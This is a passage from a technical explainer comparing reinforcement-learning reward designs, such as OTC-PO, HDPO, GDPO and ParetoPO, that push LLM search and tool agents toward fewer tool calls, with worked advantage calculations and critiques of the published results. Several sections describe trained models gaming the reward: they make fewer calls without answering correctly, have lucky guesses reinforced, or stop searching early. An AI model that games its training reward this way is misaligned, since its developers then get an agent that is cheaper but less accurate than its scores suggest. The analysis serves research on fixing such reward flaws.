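The reward also creates a training signal where an outcome reward gives none. If all four rollouts are correct, two after one search and two after two searches, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.87 and 0.87, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Much of the reduction in tool calls on easy questions probably comes from groups like this. But in these groups, training discourages a correct answer with one extra search as strongly as it discourages C's false answer under the plain outcome reward.

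PPO does not sample several rollouts of a question in one step, so the PPO version uses the cosine for every question, as if $n$ were always 0. Wang and colleagues considered recording $n$ across steps, but found that this made training much longer.

### Why multiply instead of adding?

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tool term to the correctness reward, but the model learned to earn reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. If the cosine were added, for instance, C's wrong guess would earn a full point for not searching, whereas multiplying the two terms gives it zero.

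This protection can fail in training set-ups that also give a small reward for correct formatting. If the coefficient multiplies the sum of the two rewards, a well-formatted wrong answer earns more when it uses fewer calls. Wang and colleagues accept this because fewer calls save money even when the answer is wrong, and because a correct answer still earns far more.

They also argue that multiplication preserves accuracy, following a proof from earlier work on shortening models' reasoning. But the proof assumes a policy that answers every question correctly, so it doesn't cover real models, which can gain reward by giving up some accuracy to search less. Suppose $n$ is 0 and a model is right half the time without searching. Leaving normalization aside, one search multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.87, so it has to raise accuracy above 58% to increase the average reward (0.58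 × 0.87 ≈ 0.5). If it raises accuracy to only 55%, the reward favors not searching, even though searching is more accurate.

### What OTC-PO achieved

For search, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models in the Search-R1 set-up, allowing at most four calls. The table gives exact match (EM), then the mean number of calls. "Single retrieval" fetches passages once and then answers, without reinforcement learning.

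| Model | Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Single retrieval | 0.348 / 1.00 | 0.255 / 1.00 |
| | Search-R1, PPO | 0.403 / 1.74 | 0.279 / 1.72 |
| | OTC-PO, PPO | 0.355 / 1.01 | 0.260 / 1.03 |
| | OTC-PO, GRPO | 0.444 / 1.01 | 0.365 / 1.39 |
| 7B | Single retrieval | 0.349 / 1.00 | 0.299 / 1.00 |
| | Search-R1, PPO | 0.449 / 3.28 | 0.380 / 3.74 |
| | OTC-PO, PPO | 0.446 / 1.04 | 0.383 / 1.46 |
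| | OTC-PO, GRPO | 0.444 / 0.99 | 0.366 / 1.01 |

The headline result, 68.3% fewer calls, comes from the 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on Natural Questions, where EM barely changed. The baseline there was unusually wasteful, making on average 3.28 of its four permitted searches per question on a test where most questions need only one.

Whether the GRPO version of OTC-PO gains or loses accuracy depends on the baseline. When Wang and colleagues trained Search-R1 with GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.341 on HotpotQA. OTC-PO raised that to 0.366 with 52.3% fewer calls. Compared with the PPO baseline in the table, the same OTC-PO model makes 73.1% fewer calls but scores 1.4 EM points lower.

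The smaller model lost more accuracy in exchange for fewer calls. With PPO, OTC-PO lowered its EM on Natural Questions from 0.403 to 0.355, barely above single retrieval with the same number of calls, so nearly all the benefit of training a search agent was lost. The claim is milder in the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, where "minimal tool calls" has become "less tool calls" and accuracy holds up "especially for the larger models".

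The 7-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO averages almost one search per question on both test sets, although HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. It seems to search once by default rather than adjust to each question. After the same training, the instruction-tuned model of the same size still averaged 1.96 searches per question on HotpotQA and scored higher there, at 0.386. Training a model to search well once still helps considerably, since the base model beats single retrieval by 9.5 points on Natural Questions and 6.7 on HotpotQA.

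For code, Wang and colleagues built on ToRL, a method that trains mathematics models to run Python while they reason. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, OTC-PO lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 23.3% to 20.0%. The test has 30 problems, so this is a difference of one problem, which is too small to establish a loss.

The prompt may explain part of the drop in tool calls in the search experiments. Wang and colleagues changed it to tell the model to make every search count and to answer directly if it needed no further knowledge. They did not change the prompt for the code experiments.

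Making the tool term larger with a further multiplier, $\alpha$, did not help. With PPO, raising $\alpha$ from its usual value of 1 to 2 lowered EM on Natural Questions from 0.446 to 0.354 and increased the number of tool calls from 1.04 to 1.57. Wang and colleagues think that each call then changed the reward too much for stable learning. Under GRPO, normalization would cancel the multiplier.

### The same minimum with a different formula

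Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also record the fewest calls in a correct rollout, but they add the tool term. It enters the reward only if the answer's word overlap with the reference, its F1 score, is at least 0.8:

$$R = 0.5\,\text{F1} + 0.5\,e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\;m-n)}$$

Below that threshold the second term is zero, so a wrong answer earns nothing for using few tool calls, as in OTC-PO. This suggests that the condition on correctness matters more than the choice between adding and multiplying. In the Curious group, A earns 1 and B earns 0.61.

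LightSearcher has two other parts, both added to the training prompt. One is advice that a language model writes after comparing good and bad rollouts, and the other is an example of a successful rollout. Lan and colleagues removed the parts in various combinations and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA.

| Training | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.3 | 2.16 |
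| GRPO with the tool reward | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| GRPO with advice and example | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| All parts | 54.1 | 1.62 |

Without the advice and the example, the tool reward halved the number of searches to about one per question, as with OTC-PO, and lowered F1 by 2 points. With them, it cut searches by 21% and lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. A model given some guidance on how to search seems less likely to respond to the reward by stopping early.

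Even the complete method shows signs of stopping early. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, the agent averaged 1.26 searches on questions it got wrong and 1.34 on those it got right. ReSearch, a comparable agent without the tool reward, averaged 2.39 on questions it got wrong and 2.23 on those it got right. The reward never penalizes a search in a failed rollout, but all rollouts come from the same model, so learning to search less on easy questions can also make it search less on hard ones. Lan and colleagues likewise suggest that MuSiQue's difficulty leads the model to stop searching early.

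### When a lucky guess sets the target

The lowest count on record comes from the model's luckiest attempt, which can be far from typical. If a guess without searching has a 5% chance of being right, 20 such guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. One correct guess lowers the record to zero permanently, even though the model cannot reliably answer the question without a search.

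Suppose C's guess in the Curious group had been right. Then $n$ would be 0, and the lucky guess would earn the full reward.

| Rollout | Advantage, outcome reward | Advantage, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct, one search | +0.58 | +0.66 |
| B, correct, three searches | +0.58 | −0.07 |
| C, correct by luck, no search | +0.58 | +1.01 |
| D, "I don't know" | −1.73 | −1.60 |

Training now reinforces the guess more than either researched answer, and it slightly discourages B. An outcome reward would also have reinforced the guess, but no more than the researched answers.

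The false record does little damage in later groups. If C guesses "Houston" again in one of them, A and B earn 0.87 and 0.59 instead of 1 and 0.71. Normalization turns these rewards into advantages of +1.33 and +0.60, almost the same as with the correct record. The harm therefore occurs mainly in the groups where a guess succeeds, and using only the current group's minimum would not prevent it. Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of minimum and kept the lasting record because it made training more stable.

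The record for the fewest tool calls can also be higher than necessary. If every correct rollout so far has used three searches, each earns the full reward, and the model has no incentive to try two. The method can reward a shorter solution only after the model has found it by chance.

Either way, the record leaves no allowance for checks like B's third search, since any call beyond the minimum costs reward.

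### Budgets with some slack

Where developers know roughly how many calls a task needs, they can set a limit in advance. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a limit of five turns for every question. It multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that shrinks as the agent uses more of those turns, but never falls below a fixed minimum, so a correct answer always earns some reward. This method is simple, and lucky guesses can't change the limit, but a third turn reduces the reward by the same amount whether the question needed one turn or four.

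Setting such a budget too low can reduce accuracy. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes an agent that directs other agents and tools, with the target tool cost per rollout fixed at 8. Cutting the target to 4 lowered accuracy by 3.14 points, which the paper attributes to excessive caution and the loss of cross-checking. Raising it to 12 improved accuracy by only 0.71 points, and raising it to 16 improved accuracy by 0.84.

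Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, scale the budget to the task. They built 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a file system, and had a larger model carry out conversations with them. These conversations supply a reference list of calls for each training task. If the reference has $n_{\text{gt}}$ calls, the budget $B$ and the penalty are

$$B = n_{\text{gt}} + \left\lceil 0.5\,n_{\text{gt}} \right\rceil, \qquad R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

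A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two extra calls without penalty. The penalty for calls beyond the budget has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, and an agent that makes twelve calls, six too many, loses 0.075. It loses more, 0.125, by leaving out one of the four reference calls, because that lowers coverage, the part of the reward that measures the share of reference calls the agent made.

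Rewarding coverage alone encourages an agent to try every call it can, because trying more calls makes it more likely to hit the ones on the reference list. The penalty counteracts this incentive.

To test the slack, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once without the penalty and once with a flat budget equal to the number of reference calls. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and T-Eval measures skills such as planning separately.

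| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two benchmarks, a budget without slack was worse than no penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that complex tasks often require exploratory calls, such as looking up which accounts exist, and a strict budget penalizes those calls.

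The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Regenerating the training data with a different larger model, with the reward unchanged, lowered the same 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as removing the slack did. The paper describes the results of the data change as within noise. The ablation also compares scores, not call counts, so it indicates that slack helps the agent complete tasks, but not how many calls the penalty saves.

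A reference list doesn't reflect what a particular model knows. If the list for the Curious question contained two searches, the budget would be three, and neither A nor B would receive a penalty. But A would lose coverage for skipping the first search, which it did not need. The approach works better for tasks that the calls themselves carry out, such as moving money between accounts, than for questions a model may already be able to answer.

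### When a tool call is the shortcut

For an agent that operates a computer, fewer tool calls can mean more work. Changing a whole column in a spreadsheet may take one call to a tool or a long series of clicks and keystrokes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, therefore reward short paths, counting clicks and tool calls alike, and add a separate term for using tools on the right tasks:

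$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{tool}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{length}}$$

Both new terms are zero unless the agent completes the task. $R_{\text{tool}}$ also depends on whether the task was labeled before training as suited to tools. The agent earns 1 if it makes at least one tool call on a task suited to tools, or if it makes no tool calls on a task that isn't.

$R_{\text{length}}$ compares the number of steps $s$ with the group's average $\bar s$:

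$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\bar s - s}{\bar s} & \text{if } s < \bar s \\[2ex] \exp\left(-\dfrac{s-\bar s}{30-\bar s}\right) & \text{if } s \ge \bar s \end{cases}$$

The 30 is the maximum number of steps in training. In a group that averages 15 steps, a successful rollout with 10 steps gets 1.33, one with 20 gets 0.72 and one with 30 gets 0.37. Once these values are multiplied by the weight of 0.2, the shortest and longest rollouts differ by only 0.19.

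An average is harder to distort than a minimum. One lucky shortcut among the 32 rollouts in a group shifts the average only slightly, but it immediately resets OTC-PO's minimum. However, the average also includes failures, so a few rollouts in which the agent gives up early can make every success look long by comparison. The average also falls as the agent improves, so the reward keeps favoring shorter paths without a fixed target.

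The reward was tested on OSWorld-MCP, a set of desktop tasks that an agent can do with clicks, tools or both. The base model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, solved 28.2% of the tasks. Fine-tuning on examples that mix clicks and tool calls raised this to 38.1%, and reinforcement learning with the new reward raised it to 46.9%, while the average number of steps fell from 19.3 to 14.9. Without the two new terms in the reward, accuracy was about 7 points lower after 20 training steps and fluctuated more. Both terms were removed together, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

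The agent still didn't use a tool on most of the tasks that suit tools. It solved 45.8% of these tasks, but its tool-use score on them was only 15.1%. That score appears to count tasks that the agent both solved and used a tool on. If so, two thirds of its successes used no tool, despite a bonus of 0.4 for making a single call. It solved 49.5% of the other tasks and its tool-use score on them was 47.4%, so it rarely used a tool where none was needed.

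ToolCUA solved 42.9% of the tasks with clicks alone and 46.8% when it also had tools. The other five models in that comparison all did worse with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 61.9% to 48.4%.

### Calls that differ in cost

OTC-PO counts every tool call equally. This is reasonable when the only tool is a search over a local copy of Wikipedia, but an agent may also be able to call a paid database or another language model that costs a hundred times as much. A reward based on the number of calls would then favor one expensive call over two cheap ones.

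Even with a single tool, the number of calls is only a rough guide to token use and running time. Lan and colleagues found that LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, used 21.2% fewer tokens, and took 48.6% less time to run.

*ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a model to coordinate tools and other models. The model receives a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, with separate penalties equal to the money a rollout spends and the time it takes. Another reward reflects which tools the user prefers. The designer doesn't have to guess a minimum number of calls, but does have to decide how much money or waiting time a correct answer is worth.

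## Why can a penalty on tool calls misfire, and what changes when advantages are computed separately?

OTC-PO multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of tool calls. A simpler design subtracts a small penalty for each call and gives the resulting reward to GRPO. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the same penalty can have almost no effect on the advantages in one group and dominate them in another.

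### A small penalty in a mixed group

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, analyze the general form of this reward, in which a weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of a tool term:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{tool}}$$

For a charge of 0.01 per call, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is minus the number of calls. The variance of the total within a group is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sigma_{\text{acc}}^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2 + 2\alpha\,\text{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}}, R_{\text{tool}})$$

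and GRPO divides each rollout's distance from the group mean by the square root of this. If $\alpha$ is small and the group contains both right and wrong answers, $\sigma_{\text{acc}}^2$ makes up nearly all of the variance. Two correct rollouts then differ in advantage by only about $\alpha$ times the difference in their tool terms, divided by $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$.

In the Curious group, a penalty of 0.01 per call gives rewards of 0.99, 0.97, 0 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The advantages are +1.02, +0.98, −0.99 and −1.01. A's and B's advantages differ by 0.04, whereas each differs from the wrong guess's advantage by about 2.

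Yan and colleagues conclude from this that summed rewards "fundamentally fail to curb blind tool invocation", but the derivation doesn't establish that much. If one search and three searches lead to correct answers equally often, accuracy favors neither on average, while the penalty favors one search in every group that contains both. This small, consistent effect can add up over many steps, though random variation in accuracy may hide it for a long time.

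### A large penalty rewards guessing

Raising the charge makes the difference between A and B larger, but it also changes how training treats the other rollouts.

| Charge per call | A, correct, one search | B, correct, three searches | C, wrong guess | D, "I don't know" after one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | +1.02 | +0.98 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| 0.1 | +1.21 | +0.75 | −0.87 | −1.10 |
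| 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per call, training reinforces C's false answer and discourages B's correct one. B and C tie at a penalty of one third, where B's reward is 1 − 3 × ⅓ = 0, and C ranks higher at any larger penalty. When a correct rollout with wasteful calls gets the same score as a wrong one with few calls, Yan and colleagues call it "semantic ambiguity". Even the smallest penalty ranks D below C, because D searched before giving up and C didn't search. A plain penalty on calls therefore slightly discourages honest abstention.

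If the penalty keeps growing, correctness eventually stops affecting the advantages. The four advantages approach +0.23, −1.61, +1.15 and +0.23, which depend only on the number of calls. *TAP* (2026) proves more generally that once a penalty on rule violations dominates the spread of rewards within a group, increasing it further no longer changes the advantages.

The useful range for $\alpha$ also depends on the covariance term, which reflects how strongly searching is associated with answering correctly. That association differs between questions and changes as the model learns, so a weight that works on one dataset may be too weak or too strong on another.

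### Equal accuracy brings any penalty to full size

The approximation for small $\alpha$ divides by $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$, so it fails when every rollout in the group is correct. The accuracy terms then cancel and leave

$$A_i = \frac{\alpha\,(R_{\text{tool},i} - \mu_{\text{tool}})}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{tool}}} = \frac{R_{\text{tool},i} - \mu_{\text{tool}}}{\sigma_{\text{tool}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{tool}}$ is the group's average tool term. The weight has disappeared. Suppose four correct rollouts make 1, 3, 1 and 3 calls. With a charge of 0.01, their rewards are 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.97, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. One call and three calls now differ by 2, about fifty times as much as in the Curious group. A charge of 0.001 would give the same advantages.

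Strong pressure to make fewer calls does little harm if the model can reliably answer the question with one search. But the same cancellation happens when every rollout is wrong. A plain penalty then favors the failed rollout with the fewest calls, even though the agent may have needed to search more. Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't help in either case.

*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes the same problem for a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in length into full-size advantages, which diverts training from solving harder problems. The method therefore only subtracts the group mean. On a mathematics test, the average answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from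 79.6% to 78.2%. The method also lets the model choose between three modes of reasoning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the division.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It gave agents in a text-based household simulation a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, most groups contained only failures, so most of the variation in reward came from this extra term. The largest advantages were about the same size whether the term's weight was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, and every agent ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of an agent without the extra reward. The experiment rewarded predictions, but the same algebra applies to a penalty on tool calls.

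### How HDPO separates the two advantages

Yan and colleagues propose Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), which normalizes accuracy and economy before combining them. For each question, it works as follows:

1. It gives each rollout an accuracy reward, 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, and computes the usual GRPO advantage over the whole group.
2. It gives each correct rollout a tool reward of $1/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of calls. No calls earn 1, one call earns ½ and three calls earn ¼.
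3. It computes a tool advantage by comparing the correct rollouts only with one another. Wrong rollouts get a tool advantage of 0, and so does a correct rollout if it is the only one in its group.
4. It computes a separate clipped GRPO loss from each advantage and adds the two losses, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for tools.

Before clipping takes effect, the result is the same as using a single advantage

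$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} + 0.15\,A_i^{\text{tool}}$$

In the Curious group, if all four rollouts have the right format, the accuracy advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A's tool reward is ½ and B's is ¼, so their tool advantages are +1 and −1. The combined advantages are +1.15, +0.85, −1 and −1, so C and D remain tied, as under OTC-PO.

Restricting the tool comparison to correct rollouts keeps failures from lowering the mean. If C and D were included with a reward of 0, B would get a tool advantage of +0.30 despite its three searches. Without the restriction, any correct rollout in a group with many failures would tend to look efficient in its tool use.

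When four correct rollouts make 1, 3, 1 and 3 tool calls, HDPO assigns them advantages of +0.15, −0.15, +0.15 and −0.15, compared with ±1 for a summed reward. HDPO applies the weight on the tool-call term after normalization, so normalization doesn't cancel it. When all rollouts are wrong, the accuracy and tool-call advantages are both zero, so HDPO doesn't favor wrong rollouts that make fewer calls.

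Yan and colleagues also describe an "implicit cognitive curriculum", in which the model learns to answer correctly first and to make fewer tool calls later, because few groups early in training have two or more correct rollouts. Their set-up probably weakens this effect, because they sample 16 rollouts per question and start from a model that can already solve many of the tasks. Even if the model gets a question right only one time in eight, about 61% of groups for that question will have two or more correct rollouts.

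### What Metis achieved

Metis, the model trained with HDPO, builds on Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text. It can run Python code, search the web with text, and search with an image. Before reinforcement learning, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it on published examples of tool use, filtered in three ways. They ran all the code and discarded examples in which it failed or its output didn't match the recorded output. They removed questions that the base model consistently solved without tools in eight attempts. They then used a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to reject examples with poor reasoning or pointless calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear.

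For reinforcement learning they used about 5,000 questions, 45% on perception, 36% on search, and 19% on mathematics and general reasoning. They kept only questions that produced both successes and failures in eight trial rollouts. This removes the groups in which a summed reward would behave worst, at least at the start of training. As the model improves, it will answer some of the remaining questions correctly in every rollout.

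Metis beat its base model on all 13 benchmarks. Its score rose from 86.4 to 91.1 on V\* Bench, which tests the search for small details in images, and from 46.3 to 54.1 on reasoning questions about scientific charts. Its average across five tests of mathematics and logic rose from 59.4 to 66.9, but most of this gain came from one test, WeMath, which rose from 38.8 to 65.2. The average gain on the other four was 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues claim on their code page that Metis has the best accuracy among open 8-billion-parameter agents across the 13 benchmarks, but in their own results SenseNova-MARS-8B scored higher on V\* Bench, at 92.2.

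Tool use fell from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with HDPO. A drop this large is strong evidence that the tool term reduced calls, but weaker evidence that the agent learned when to call, because an agent that uses tools 2% of the time is close to one that never uses them. The benchmarks cover perception, documents, mathematics and logic, where the image or problem often contains all the information needed. None tests search, even though search questions made up over a third of the reinforcement-learning data. The paper gives individual examples of search, such as looking up the width of a chamber in the Tomb of Cyrus, but these can't show how often Metis skips a search it needs.

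The system prompt may also contribute to the low rate. It tells the model to minimize unnecessary tool use and not to call tools to confirm what it already knows. B's third search, which confirmed where McComb is, would break that instruction.

### The missing comparison

Yan and colleagues tested HDPO by varying the tool weight on the same model and training data. With a weight of 0, HDPO is ordinary GRPO with no tool term.

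| Training | V\* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | Chart reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| Weight 0 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| Weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| Weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| Weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

The tool term raised accuracy on most of these benchmarks at every weight. On V\* Bench, however, weights of 0.10 and 0.20 did worse than no tool term, and only 0.15 did better. This narrow peak could be partly due to chance, and choosing the best of three weights on the benchmarks themselves makes the chosen one look better than it is. The ablation also doesn't include tool-use rates, so how many calls each weight eliminated is unknown.

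The paper never trains a model on the summed reward it criticizes. Its ablation compares HDPO with a version that has no tool term, so it supports rewarding economical tool use but doesn't show that computing the advantages separately is better than adding the rewards.

A fair test would add HDPO's own tool reward, which only correct rollouts can earn, to the accuracy reward before normalization. With a weight of 0.8, this sum gives the Curious group advantages of +1.15, +0.84, −0.99 and −0.99, almost the same as HDPO's. As in LightSearcher, a wrong guess earns nothing for saving calls. So in this group, HDPO's benefit comes from conditioning the tool reward on correctness and choosing a suitable weight, and a summed reward can do both. The two methods clearly differ when all rollouts are correct, where the sum gives advantages of ±1 and HDPO gives ±0.15. The experiment doesn't test whether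 that difference improves a trained agent.

Summed rewards have also worked in practice. Abdelaziz and colleagues included a budget penalty in a summed reward and found it helpful. They list GRPO's normalization as a benefit because it scales the penalty with the difficulty of the batch.

Limiting a tool reward to correct rollouts may have its own drawback. *FaithEyes* (2026) trained an agent with a reward for the share of its tool calls that were helpful. When only correct rollouts could earn this reward, the average number of calls fell sharply towards zero and never recovered. According to the paper, the model had no incentive to keep its code executable on questions it couldn't yet answer. A tool reward independent of correctness avoided the collapse. HDPO's tool reward is also limited to correct rollouts, and it favors fewer calls, so it can't teach a model to make better calls on questions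 where all its attempts fail.

### Normalizing every reward separately

*GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), directly compares summed and separated rewards, though the comparison doesn't involve counting tool calls. The method normalizes each reward over the whole group, adds the resulting advantages with chosen weights, and normalizes the total again over the training batch. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), scaled each reward by its variance so that all contributed equally.

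The argument against summing rewards starts from a group of two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the other earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the second result is better. In that case, GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 before normalizing over the batch.

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to write tool calls, with one reward for matching the reference calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with summed rewards to 32.8% with GDPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The share of responses in the correct format also rose, from 76.3% to 80.7% for the smaller model and from 81.6% to 82.2% for the larger one.

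Their experiments on mathematics are closer to the problem of economy. They used one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. They also tried a conditional length reward, which only correct responses could earn. The table gives accuracy and the share of overlong responses for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME problems. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

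| Method | Separate length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards, GRPO | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, GDPO was more accurate than summed rewards on all five mathematics test sets and produced fewer overlong responses on each. With the unconditional reward, it was more accurate on only three. These results give some experimental support for combining separate normalization with conditioning, as HDPO does, though they concern length rather than tool calls.

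Changing the weights was less effective. Reducing the weight of the unconditional length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 points. The models earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell at first. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximize the easier reward whatever its weight. Making fewer calls is also easier to learn than finding correct answers, so a penalty on calls may cause the same problem.

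GDPO compares tool rewards across the whole group, even when only correct rollouts can earn them. With HDPO's tool reward and weight, it would give the Curious group advantages of +1.23, +1.05, −1.14 and −1.14 before normalizing over the batch. A and B differ by 0.18, compared with 0.30 under HDPO, because part of the tool reward now repeats the distinction between right and wrong answers.

Separate normalization can also give minor rewards too much influence. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports four attempts with GDPO or variants of it. None beat a baseline that combined the rewards and counted the minor ones only when the answer was correct. In the attempt with plain GDPO, five separately normalized rewards diluted the signal for correct answers. Two of the other attempts had technical failures, so the log is weak evidence of how well GDPO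 works when properly set up. The dilution, however, follows from the arithmetic, since five rewards with equal weights and equal spread leave correctness with only a fifth of the total weight.

The final normalization, which HDPO does not have, also has a side effect. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, this normalization multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $B$ is the number of groups in the batch and $M$ is the number in which rewards vary. If only a quarter of the groups still contain both right and wrong answers, their advantages double.

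### Ranking rollouts by accuracy and economy

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParetoPO, which ranks rollouts without adding the two rewards. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and economy and strictly better on at least one. Rollouts that no other rollout dominates get rank 1. The method then sets those aside, gives rank 2 to the undominated rollouts among the rest, and so on.

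The tool reward is $e^{-0.7\,|m-n|}$, where $m$ is the number of calls and $n$ is the fewest calls in a successful rollout, as in OTC-PO. In a group with $N$ ranks, a rollout of rank $\rho$ gets a base advantage of $N - \rho + 1$. A weighted sum of the accuracy reward (weight 0.6) and the tool reward (weight 0.4) then adjusts the advantages of rollouts within the same rank up or down by at most 0.25.

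| Rollout | Accuracy | Tool reward | Rank | Advantage | Minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, one search | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 | +1.00 |
| B, correct, three searches | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | +0.25 |
| C, wrong guess | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| D, "I don't know" | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

B shares a rank with D because the tool reward doesn't depend on correctness. B is more accurate and D is more economical, so neither dominates the other. Only the weights put B ahead, and weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for economy would reverse the order. When Li and colleagues trained with those weights, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 48.0 to 41.3. D ranks above C here only because the formula penalizes C for making fewer calls than the minimum, and D would have lost this lead if it had searched twice.

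Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. If four correct rollouts make one, two, three and four calls, the best and worst ranks differ by 3. If all the rollouts in a group make the minimum number of calls and some are wrong, there are only two ranks, so right and wrong answers differ by 1. Unless a later step rescales the ranks, a few extra calls can matter more than a wrong answer.

ParetoPO nevertheless reports the best results among the methods it compares. For the Search-R1 set-up, the table gives exact match in percent, then tool calls per question.

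| Model | Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Search-R1 | 40.4 / 1.4 | 31.2 / 1.8 |
| | MO-GRPO | 41.2 / 1.8 | 32.0 / 1.9 |
| | OTC-PO | 44.4 / 1.0 | 36.5 / 1.4 |
| | ParetoPO | 48.0 / 0.9 | 42.2 / 1.2 |
| 7B | Search-R1 | 39.9 / 1.7 | 34.1 / 2.1 |
| | MO-GRPO | 41.5 / 1.4 | 33.1 / 1.6 |
| | OTC-PO | 44.4 / 1.0 | 36.6 / 1.0 |
| | ParetoPO | 50.1 / 0.9 | 45.2 / 0.9 |

The ranking explains only part of this lead. When Li and colleagues replaced it with ordinary GRPO advantages on the combined reward, the 3-billion-parameter model still reached 46.9 on Natural Questions with 1.0 calls. The ranking added 1.1 points, less than a third of the 3.6-point lead over OTC-PO. The OTC-PO results match the figures that Wang and colleagues originally published, while ParetoPO uses several later improvements to GRPO, and this difference may account for some of the rest. The variant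 without ranking was also more accurate than Search-R1 and made fewer calls, which is further evidence that a summed reward can work.

Before the ranking stage, ParetoPO trains for one pass through the data on the weighted sum, multiplied by a factor that grows when the model finds better combinations of accuracy and economical tool use. In the published algorithm, this factor is the same for every rollout in a training step, so GRPO's normalization should cancel it. Removing the factor lowered exact match by 0.7 points on Natural Questions and 0.9 on a mathematics test. If the factor does cancel, these differences show roughly how much results vary by chance, which makes the 1.1-point gain from ranking less convincing.

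### Nine calls against ten

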